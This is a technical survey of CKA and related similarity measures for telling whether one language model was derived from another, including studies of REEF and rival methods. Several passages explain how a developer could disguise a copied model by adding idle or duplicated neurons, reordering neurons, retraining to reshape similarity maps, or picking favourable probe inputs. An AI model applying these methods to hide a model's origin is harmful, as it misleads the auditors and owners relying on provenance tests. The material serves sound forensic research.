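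Davari and colleagues tested this first on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, separated by a small gap, and moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same and a flat boundary still separated them, but CKA between the original and altered data soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the distance grows. Using an RBF kernel didn't prevent this drop unless its bandwidth was so small that it captured only very local relationships.

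They then used the last hidden layer of a convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes for 10,000 images, and moved one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA with the original representation quickly dropped towards zero, even though one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to be moved very far, which is a much more extreme change than moving the whole class. The single-image result is therefore more of a warning about extreme cases.

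In these tests Davari and colleagues edited the activations by hand. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes how to get the same effect in a working network by adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The output stays the same for every input because nothing downstream receives the neuron's activation, but its activation is still included when CKA is calculated. If the neuron responds strongly to one class, it moves that class away from the rest. A developer could use it to make a copied model look unlike its parent. Adding similar neurons to two unrelated networks would instead raise their CKA, as in the example with ten inputs. An extra neuron widens the layer, so an investigator with access to the weights could spot it.

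Davari and colleagues also continued training a CIFAR-10 network to produce CKA maps of their choosing. The training objective kept the network's outputs close to the original ones while pushing its map towards a target. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also produced maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, all with accuracy above 85%.

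They specified the target but not how the training procedure should reach it. One of the altered networks had moved a group of images from a single class far away from everything else, much as in their theorem. These maps compare layers within one network, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a child network can be made to look unrelated to its parent, but it does show that ordinary training methods can find changes that alter the maps while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point.

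### Similarity that comes from the inputs

CKA can also be high because some probe inputs already resemble each other more than others do. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, almost any network will give them similar activations in its early layers. Both networks' Gram matrices then contain some of the similarity structure of the photographs.

Davari and colleagues compared a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 with one that had memorized random labels for the same images, and with an untrained network. CKA was fairly high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the filters the networks applied to the images looked completely different.

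In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues compared a pretrained ResNet-18 with a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and found a CKA of 0.95 in the first layer. Two networks with random weights scored 0.99. By this measure, the fine-tuned network was less similar to its parent than two random networks were to each other, which is awkward for tests of lineage.

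Their remedy is to subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain. Let $K_0$ be the table of inner products between the raw inputs. One fits *K* as a multiple of $K_0$ and keeps the remainder:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix can't have, so they remove these and rescale before computing CKA as usual. As an illustration, suppose that each network's table is the sum of $K_0$ and another table a third as large, and that these additional tables have nothing in common with each other or with $K_0$. The cosine between the networks' tables is then 9/10, while the cosine between the remainders is 0.

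After the correction, the parent and child scored higher (0.72) than the random networks (0.43), as they should. But the demonstration used only 20 images, and such a small probe set may also have inflated the original scores.

In a larger test on the full CIFAR-10 test set, Cui and colleagues also compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the other on CIFAR-10. In the third and fourth blocks of the network, ordinary CKA scored none of the trained pairs clearly higher than the random pairs, whereas the corrected version scored all 50 clearly higher. Neither version could separate the two groups in deeper blocks. The correction assumes that the inputs' effect on the Gram matrix is additive, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in deep layers.

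Input similarity also makes scores from different probe sets hard to compare. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then measured the CKA between the original and each version on text in that version's language. Versions in languages closer to English should stay closer to the original, because English made up the largest share of its training data. The average rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. The Russian version had an oddly high CKA because the Russian probe texts gave similar activations in both models. So a parent and child that score 0.9 on one set of prompts are not necessarily closer than a pair that scores 0.8 on another.

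This problem is smaller if all the comparisons use the same probe set. Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA remains meaningful within a single domain, where they expect the two versions to give similar conclusions. But the inputs still raise the null baseline.

### How far the function determines the representation

The examples so far rely on deliberate edits or unusual inputs. A more general question is whether two networks that compute the same function must represent inputs the same way.

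Braun and colleagues answered this question for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, which compute $W_2W_1x$. As in the argument for CCA, the second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden representation, so the representation can change almost arbitrarily while the output stays the same. In one of their examples, the points that represent the inputs form the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden neurons that recognizes handwritten digits, they made the activations for 1,024 images together form a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

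The reverse also holds, because two networks can share a hidden layer and use it to compute different functions.

Networks do not normally end up with elephants in their hidden layers, so something must restrict the choice. Braun and colleagues considered several possible restrictions. Good performance on new data was not enough, and nor was robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights was. Noise in the outgoing weights does more damage if the activations are large, and noise in the incoming weights does more damage if the outgoing weights are large. Up to constants, the expected extra error is

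$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where each column of *X* is one input. All the optimal networks that minimize this sum have the same Gram matrix.

We can check this with the two small networks we used earlier to compare the measures. Their neurons had activations (2*u*, *v*) and (*u*, 2*v*), and their CKA was 0.47. Suppose the output has to reproduce *u* and *v*. A neuron with activations *su* then needs an outgoing weight of 1/*s*, and it contributes 4*s*² + 1/*s*² to the sum. This contribution is smallest at *s* ≈ 0.71, and the same is true for *v*. Both networks would therefore end up with the same scales, and their CKA would be 1.

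Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, push networks in a similar direction. But minimizing weight size generally leads to a different Gram matrix than minimizing sensitivity to weight noise. Two networks with the same function can therefore have a CKA below 1, even if each minimizes one of these quantities.

*Contravariance Theory* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about convergence, but not about raw CKA. Its main theorems concern minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons, on tasks hard enough to use every neuron. Under further conditions, if the final layers of two such networks are linear transformations of each other, their earlier layers must match neuron by neuron, up to scale.

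An earlier example used copies of a neuron to raise CKA. The paper proves that copies can also bring it close to zero, even when the two representations are exactly linearly aligned. Start with two neurons whose centered activations are uncorrelated and equally strong. In one network, make *M* copies of the first neuron and divide its outgoing weight among them. In the other, do the same with the second neuron. Both networks still compute exactly the original function, and each representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Yet

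$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. One can get back to 1 by removing the differences in scale and number of copies before computing the score. The networks with copies are obviously not minimal, but large language models may not be minimal either, since developers can often prune them without much loss.

In the other direction, the paper shows that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation and a uniform scaling must bring one representation close to the other. For 200 inputs and a participation ratio of 50, its bound implies that a CKA of 0.99 leaves at most about 28% of the variance unmatched. At 0.9 the bound rises to 89%, which guarantees very little. The bound also applies to variance rather than individual inputs, so a few outliers can still account for most of the match.

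### Nearly the same outputs

Two models usually differ a little in their outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that whether a small difference in outputs implies a small difference in representations depends on how one measures the difference.

They consider models that turn an input *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), the embedding, and assign each possible output *y* the probability

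$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}.$$

Language models have this form, with *g*(*y*) as a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors vary in every available direction, then their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change CKA, so two models with identical outputs can have a CKA below 1.

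If the two models' probabilities are only nearly equal, their representations need not even be linearly related. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Suppose two models both give a photograph a 99.99% chance of showing a cat, but the first gives a dog 100 times the probability of a spaceship, and the second does the reverse. If these are the only three options, the KL divergence is only about 0.0005, because the models disagree about outcomes to which both give very low probabilities. But the first model must represent the photograph as nearer to dogs, and the second as nearer to spaceships.

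Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. They rearrange the clusters of embeddings that belong to different labels, then make both models increasingly confident. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings stayed at about 0.001.

They also found this kind of rearrangement in networks they had trained normally on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example shows that training can rearrange the clusters but doesn't confirm the theorem.

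To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance between output distributions, based on how much the differences in log-probabilities vary. It gives weight to disagreements about unlikely outputs, such as the dog and the spaceship. If this distance is at most ε and the embeddings have *M* dimensions, then the paper's measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for this bound to fall below 1, the maximum dissimilarity. The bound was too loose to be informative for the CIFAR-10 networks, and it applies only to the final embeddings, while lineage tests often use middle layers.

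A model trained to imitate another model's outputs may come very close to them in KL divergence without acquiring a similar representation, so a low CKA between the two models can't rule out distillation.

### Using CKA with these weaknesses in mind

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and they do not conclude that researchers should stop using CKA. They note that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. Their warning is strongest for models whose training procedure is unknown, which are also the models people most want to trace. They give public pretrained models as an example.

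Some of the weaknesses are easy to check for. One can recompute the score without the few inputs that have the largest activations, which would bring it from 0.77 back to 0.01 in the example with ten moved inputs. One can also subtract the similarity of the inputs, or see whether neighbour overlap ranks candidate parents the same way. Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with, because copying neurons or adding idle ones can lower the score between a parent and its child as far as one likes. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence against descent if the developer had a reason to hide it.

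If many representations can support the same function, as Braun and colleagues describe, that may help with tracing lineage. Independently trained networks may learn different representations, whereas a fine-tuned child starts with its parent's. The child also inherits the scales of its parent's neurons and the number of near-copies among them, which are partly arbitrary. Correcting CKA for differences in scale and duplication makes sense for testing whether two networks compute the same thing, but it could remove some of the evidence that one came from the other.

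## Do separately trained networks learn the same representations?

If training pulls all networks towards one representation, the similarity scores of unrelated networks rise towards those of parent-child pairs, and a lineage test loses specificity. Researchers have looked for this convergence in single neurons, in the distances between representations of different inputs, and in the information a linear decoder can extract. The results differ across the three.

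### Matching neurons across seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random weights. The four performed almost identically, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, over a large set of photographs. (In the convolutional layers, they counted each filter as one neuron.)

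Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none. The share of neurons without a match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, then 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in the next four. One explanation is that networks divide the same information among their neurons differently. For example, one network might represent faces with six neurons and another with five, so the neurons don't pair up even though the two groups carry much the same information. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared small subspaces (the patterns one can make from weighted sums of a few neurons) but not the particular neurons that span them.

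CKA is invariant to rotation, so it does not detect this difference between seeds. Because a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's neurons, a measure that matches neurons one by one might separate related models from unrelated ones better than CKA does. However, the comparison must use a property that varies between seeds. Average activation varied a lot from neuron to neuron within each network, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical in all four networks. Comparing models by that distribution would make every pair look alike.

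### Recurrent networks and the mark of their design

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared many more networks on much simpler tasks. The study combined four recurrent architectures with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task. In one task, the network received three inputs that occasionally switched between 1 and −1, and had to remember the latest value of each.

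When they compared the networks with SVCCA, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. CKA gave similar clusters. But the networks had mostly found the same solution. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in while its input is constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, with unstable ones in between that steered it from one memory to another. The map of possible moves between these points was very similar across architectures. (They left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total.)

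On another task, trained networks with the ReLU activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, were closer on average to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with a different function, tanh. The score reflected the activation function more than whether the network could do the task.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes the boldest claim of convergence, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large models learn something about the world that produces them.

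The paper gives three reasons to expect this. A model that must do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than a model that does one. Larger models are better able to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

It also gives a mathematical argument for an idealized world made up of discrete events. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the inner product of its responses to observations *a* and *b* becomes

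$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of getting *a* and *b* as a nearby pair and *c* is a constant. If dogs appear near leashes 20 times as often as chance would predict, that entry in the Gram matrix is log 20, or about 3.0, plus the constant. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one piece of text, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and for texts, so a network that has only seen pictures ends up with the same Gram matrix as one that has only read, except for the constant.

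Centering removes the constant, so the CKA between these two networks would be exactly 1. In that case, no measure based on centered Gram matrices could distinguish a network's descendant from an unrelated network, and any trace of descent would have to lie in the individual neurons or the weights.

Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with events. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and a photograph cannot easily convey an idea such as a belief in free speech. The paper acknowledges this, and reports that language models' representations matched those of vision models better when captions were more detailed. It also predicts that narrow systems, such as one used only to predict protein structures, will have less in common with other models.

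Other objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across media but argues that reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity cannot settle what a representation is about. These objections matter little for lineage, because two unrelated models with the same Gram matrix would be a problem for a CKA test whether or not the matrix depicted reality.

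### How strong is the evidence for it?

The paper's first experiment compared 78 vision models by how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped from one model to another. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. But 49 of the 78 were small networks of one type, each trained on a different dataset, some of them synthetic. Weak models may have differed from each other partly because their training images were so different. The 78 also included CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and fine-tuned versions of it. Some pairs therefore shared a lineage, and the experiment did not separate them from the rest.

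The second experiment used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions to compare language models with vision models, where common descent is much less of a concern. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions overlapped with a vision model's neighbours among the images. The overlap reached 0.16. An early attempt with CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

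Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison, again with 1,024 inputs, on the 204 pairs whose scores they calibrated by shuffling the inputs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
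| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend in the measures that use all distances was an artefact of model size, but the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, presumably because debiasing corrects for width but not for choosing the best layer pair.

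Some of the trend in linear CKA remains, with a correlation of 0.45, and it isn't obvious why when none remains in debiased CKA. The exact figures also depend on the models. On the smaller set of 48 pairs, a measure that is identical to linear CKA for centered data fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The 204 pairs also contain less information than 204 independent pairs would, because they come from only 12 language models and 17 vision models.

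Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Their evidence about distances is rather weak. It comes from CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of networks. With the bandwidth they used, 0.1, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a kernel value of exp(−50), which is practically zero. If typical distances were that large, the Gram matrix would be almost diagonal, leaving almost nothing to compare.

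They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. They add that no true scale of similarity exists to check the scores against, so they can report evidence for convergence but can't prove it. They don't explain why networks would agree on neighbours but not on distances. The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with video models, though only the larger video models showed a clear rise in neighbour overlap.

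For lineage, the level of similarity between unrelated models matters more than the trend. An overlap of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model leaves plenty of room for relatives to score higher, but lineage disputes are about pairs of language models, which have far more in common. Tang and colleagues' average of 0.69 for unrelated language models, measured with debiased CKA, is therefore a better baseline for a lineage test. The trend still matters, because if similarity among unrelated models rises with capability, a threshold set on today's models may be too low for the next ones.

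### What stays particular to a family of vision models

Convergence is incomplete, because researchers can still sort models into groups by their representations. The 35 vision models that Wu and colleagues studied had all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so differences in data could not explain the differences between families. In the table, *d*′ is the gap between the average within-family and between-family scores, relative to the scores' spread. The last column shows how many pairs would fall on the wrong side of a threshold halfway between the two averages if both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

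| Measure | What it compares | *d*′ | Pairs on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Distances between inputs | 3.95 | 2% |
| Linear CKA | Inner products between inputs | 3.91 | 3% |
| Soft matching | Responses of single neurons | 3.59 | 4% |
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 2.96 | 7% |
| Linear regression | Neurons predicted from weighted sums | 2.09 | 15% |
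| PWCCA | Correlated weighted sums | 1.55 | 22% |
| SVCCA | Correlated weighted sums of the main components | 1.02 | 31% |

Soft matching pairs up the neurons of two networks, allowing fractional matches so that the networks can have different widths. It separated families of networks almost as well as the measures that compare distances. Measures that compare only the information a linear decoder could extract separated them much less well. One interpretation is that networks of all families learn much the same linearly decodable information, while the arrangement of the inputs and the responses of single neurons depend more on the network's architecture and training. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak results reflect convergence, the demands of the task or shortcomings of the measures. Shortcomings of the measures are a real possibility, given how badly CCA behaves when neurons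 outnumber inputs.

They also merged the similarity scores from all the measures using similarity network fusion, a technique from genetics that strengthens links that appear in several measures. This raised *d*′ to 12.42, partly because the technique pulls together models that already share neighbours. In the merged scores, self-supervised models (trained without labels) formed a single cluster. Self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised Transformers than to convolutional networks trained with labels.

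Models in one of these families share a recipe but may not share any weights, so the separation reveals a model's recipe but not which model it came from.

### Family and release date in language models

Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, studied 43 language models from ten families, with between 100 million and 14 billion weights. They examined which grammatical differences between sentences each model emphasized, instead of comparing activations directly. Their test sentences, about 7,700 artificial ones such as "The woman who sees the girl likes the queen", varied in 12 features, including the type of relative clause, the number and gender of the nouns, and the verb.

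For each layer, they predicted the distance between the representations of sentences *i* and *j* from the differences between the sentences:

$$\hat D_{ij} = \sqrt{\delta_{ij}^{\top} W \delta_{ij}}.$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ lists how much the two sentences differ in each of the 12 features, and *W* is a matrix of learned weights. They then shuffled one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became, which gave a profile of the features that matter most at each layer. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they stretched one model's sequence of profiles to fit the other's.

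Jalouzot and colleagues then tested which facts about two models best predicted how similar their profiles were. Release date was the best predictor, followed by model family. Size, depth and the amount of training text mattered less, and the type of architecture hardly mattered. For instance, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a Transformer, had a profile close to that of a layer in Mamba-790M, a much smaller model that is not a Transformer. The Pythia layer's profile was far from that of the corresponding layer in Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is closer to Pythia in both architecture and size. Pythia and Mamba are older models, and both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

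The profiles capture only part of what the models represent. The predicted distances had a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the actual distances in the middle layers, but only about 0.2 in the first and last layers. The sentences also cover a narrow range of grammar, so a model could have quirks that none of the 12 features would capture.

The effect of family is a problem for lineage tests, at least for measures that behave like these profiles. Pythia's developers trained each size of the model from its own random weights, so the models are unrelated under the definition used here, yet they have similar profiles. In other families, the smaller models do descend from larger ones. Meta made the smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning an 8-billion-weight Llama and then distilling from larger models. A study that treats family membership as lineage mixes these two cases.

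### Why release date is a confounder

Release date, which has no effect on a network by itself, stands in for choices that change together over the years, such as the activation function, the method of encoding word order, the amount of computation and the kinds of training text. Jalouzot and colleagues used it because many of these choices are closely correlated and developers don't disclose others.

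Release date is also linked to descent, because developers usually fine-tune recent models. A child therefore tends to appear soon after its parent, while two models picked at random may be years apart. As a result, a measure that responded only to date could appear to detect lineage. Suppose the similarity of any two models is 0.9 minus 0.1 for each year between their releases, whether or not they share weights. If children appear half a year after their parents on average, and the unrelated pairs in the test set are three years apart, the average similarities are 0.85 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 would seem to separate the two groups well. But two unrelated models released in the same month would score 0.9, higher than most parent-child pairs.

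People usually argue about the lineage of models released close together. Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air both came out in 2025 and had similar designs, which helped make the accusation of copying plausible. To remove release date as a confounder, each related pair in a test set needs an unrelated counterpart with a similar gap in release dates, and preferably the same architecture and training data. One could also include release date in a statistical model of the scores, but that works only if the data contain enough unrelated pairs from the same period.

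### Do the same features recur?

Matching single neurons may be too strict a test of convergence, since a network can spread one feature over several neurons. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) sets out a version of the Platonic hypothesis in which the shared representation is sparse, meaning that each input involves only a few of many possible features. Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. A feature can help trace lineage only if it doesn't recur in every model, and one found only in a model and its descendants would be an excellent signature.

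Li and colleagues measured sparse matches across seeds before these autoencoders were used on language models. They predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, the predictions needed an average of 2.5 neurons and had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37 without the penalty. In the first layer, they needed 4.7 neurons and had an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48, compared with about 0.5 in every layer under the heaviest penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper features differed between seeds or whether their method had failed to find the match.

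Sparse autoencoders complicate the comparison because each starts from its own random weights, so two trained on the same layer of the same model may learn different dictionaries. If those two shared 60% of their features, and autoencoders trained on two unrelated models shared 45%, then only 15 percentage points of the second pair's 55% mismatch would be due to the models. Autoencoders trained on a parent model and its child could not be expected to share much more than 60% either, however similar the models were.

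To test whether one model was fine-tuned from another, an investigator can train a single autoencoder on the suspected parent and apply it, unchanged, to the other model. It should reconstruct a fine-tuned child's activations fairly well, because the child starts with the same neurons in the same order. It should fail on an unrelated model, even one that has learned the same features. It would also fail on a child whose neurons someone had reordered, unless the investigator first worked out the new order.

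## Can CKA tell a derived model from an unrelated one?

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar test before they turned to CKA. They trained small classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of layer 18 in Llama-2-7b, then applied the classifiers unchanged to other models. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral.

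Reordering the neurons defeats this test, as it would defeat an autoencoder. The classifiers also can't handle a pruned model that has fewer neurons than its parent. CKA has neither problem, so Zhang and colleagues based their method, REEF, on it. Later papers use REEF as the main baseline but disagree widely about how well it works.

### The original results

REEF's score is the ordinary linear CKA between two models at layer 18, on 200 items from TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues treated a score below 0.5 as low, and later papers use 0.5 as the cutoff.

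In the main experiment the parent was Llama-2-7b. Models derived from it had an average score of 0.96 across layers, and unrelated models such as Qwen-1.5-7b and Baichuan-2-7b had an average of 0.24. At layer 18 the two averages were 0.997 and 0.22, so Zhang and colleagues used only that layer from then on. They also tested how well the score survives common changes to a model:

| Change to the parent | Models tested | Score with the parent |
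|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million to 700 billion tokens | Six derived from Llama-2-7b | 0.995–0.999 |
| Pruning individual weights | Three derived from Llama-2-7b | 0.999 |
| Pruning whole neurons and layers, in most cases with further training | Six versions of Sheared-Llama | 0.93–0.999 |
| Merging the weights of three models | Evollm-jp-7b, with each of its parents | 0.94–0.96 |
| Reordering or rescaling the neurons | Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b, Qwen-1.5-7b | 1 |

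The most impressive result is for Llemma-7b, a mathematics model. Its developers trained it on 700 billion tokens beyond Llama-2's original 2 trillion, and its CKA similarity to Llama-2 was still 0.996.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade their own test by fine-tuning a model to move its representation away from its parent's. This ruined the model, but there are other ways to evade the test. Adding idle or duplicated neurons can lower CKA without affecting the model's output.

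One of the reported successes is doubtful. FuseLLM-7b starts from the weights of Llama-2-7b and learns from the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and Zhang and colleagues counted both as correct identifications. But neither of these models supplied any weights to FuseLLM. If derivation requires inherited weights, as it does here, both results are false positives.

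### The same test on other models

Tang and colleagues applied REEF to newer models in October 2026 and got nearly the opposite result. Debiased CKA between pairs of the seven unrelated models averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, so even the least similar pair was above the cutoff. The highest score was between two sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a developer and probably much of their training data. But Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, which come from different companies, still scored 0.77.

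A larger test used eight models from each of the seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. It compared all 56 with the 14 base and instruction-tuned models that developers most often build on. (An instruction-tuned or "Instruct" model is a base model fine-tuned to follow requests.) This gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, excluding comparisons of a model with itself.

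At the 0.5 cutoff, REEF labelled all 770 pairs as related, but only 98 of them (13%) were. Its true positive rate was therefore 100% and its true negative rate 0%, so the label gave no information about whether a pair was related.

The scores themselves did contain some information. Related pairs averaged 0.89 and unrelated pairs 0.73, so a higher cutoff would have done better.

Correcting the small-sample bias made little difference. Tang and colleagues checked this on the 14 base and Instruct models:

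| | Related pairs, average | Unrelated pairs, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

The gap between the averages grew from 0.125 to 0.155, but the two groups still overlapped. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored higher with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than with its own Instruct version (0.674).

We can use the size of the correction to estimate how many directions matter in these layers. If we replace the width in the earlier formula for bias with the participation ratio γ, the unrelated averages give

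$$0.718 \approx \frac{\gamma + 200\times 0.646}{\gamma + 200},$$

so γ is about 51. The layers have thousands of neurons, but for this purpose they behave as if they had about 50. The bias is therefore much smaller than the 0.976 for random numbers would suggest, and most of the similarity between these unrelated models is real.

### How the choice of inputs changes the verdict

A different team, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), tested REEF in *SELF*, their paper on a rival method that uses only weights. They compared Llama-2-7b with seven unrelated models on five sets of inputs, using 200 items from each set.

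| Inputs | Lowest score | Average | Highest score | Models above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 7 of 7 |

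The models are the same in every row, so lineage can't explain the differences in score. An accuser who wanted to claim somebody else's model could choose film reviews to raise the score, and a developer hiding a model's origin might look for inputs that lower it. At the very least, the two sides would have to agree on the inputs before anyone computed a score.

The original REEF paper reported part of this. The gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on ToxiGen, so Zhang and colleagues recommended TruthfulQA. But they based this on comparisons with Llama-2-7b. Tang and colleagues used TruthfulQA too, but their unrelated models still had high scores.

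### Models with the same architecture

Most unrelated models in these tests differ from the parent in architecture as well as in weights. Two exceptions are Amber and OpenLLaMA-7B, which use Llama's architecture but were trained from their own random weights on other data. *REEF* reported that both had low similarity with Llama-2-7b. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured their CKA with Llama-2-7b-chat, the conversational version, and got 0.37 for Amber and 0.42 for OpenLLaMA. Four models fine-tuned from Llama-2 scored between 0.74 and 0.998 with the chat version.

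This is the best evidence in favour of CKA, because a shared architecture does not seem to be enough to produce a false match. The scores of 0.37 and 0.42 are higher than the 0.22 for models of other designs, which suggests that architecture has some effect, but it's hard to say how much from only two models. Amber and OpenLLaMA also differ from Llama-2 in their training data. The strictest control would differ only in the seed, and none of the studies discussed here tested such a pair.

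Other results in the same paper are much less favourable. Two unrelated pairs scored high: ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B at 0.91, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B at 0.86. Some related pairs scored very low. Solar-10.7B, an earlier model from Upstage, contains the layers of Mistral-7B, some of them duplicated to increase the depth from 32 layers to 48, but it scored only 0.32 with Mistral-7B. When Liu and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat with one pruning method, the pruned copy scored 0.28 with the original. The same treatment of Vicuna, another descendant of Llama-2, gave 0.001.

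No single cutoff can deal with these cases. One low enough to connect Solar with Mistral would also connect ChatGLM2 with Llama 3.

### Why do the papers disagree?

REEF's scores for unrelated models average 0.22 at layer 18, far below the 0.46 that Tang and colleagues found for networks with random weights. The estimator is not the main reason for this gap. Tang and colleagues removed the bias in CKA, while REEF uses ordinary CKA, whose bias can only have raised its scores. It would be strange if Llama-2 and Mistral, which both answer questions competently, had less in common than two untrained networks.

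The age of the models doesn't seem to explain it either. Tang and colleagues used newer models than REEF's developers did, and newer models may be more alike. But the seven unrelated models in *SELF* range from GPT2-Large, released in 2019, to InternLM2.5, released in 2024, and on TruthfulQA the older model scored higher with Llama-2-7b (0.23) than the newer one did (0.19).

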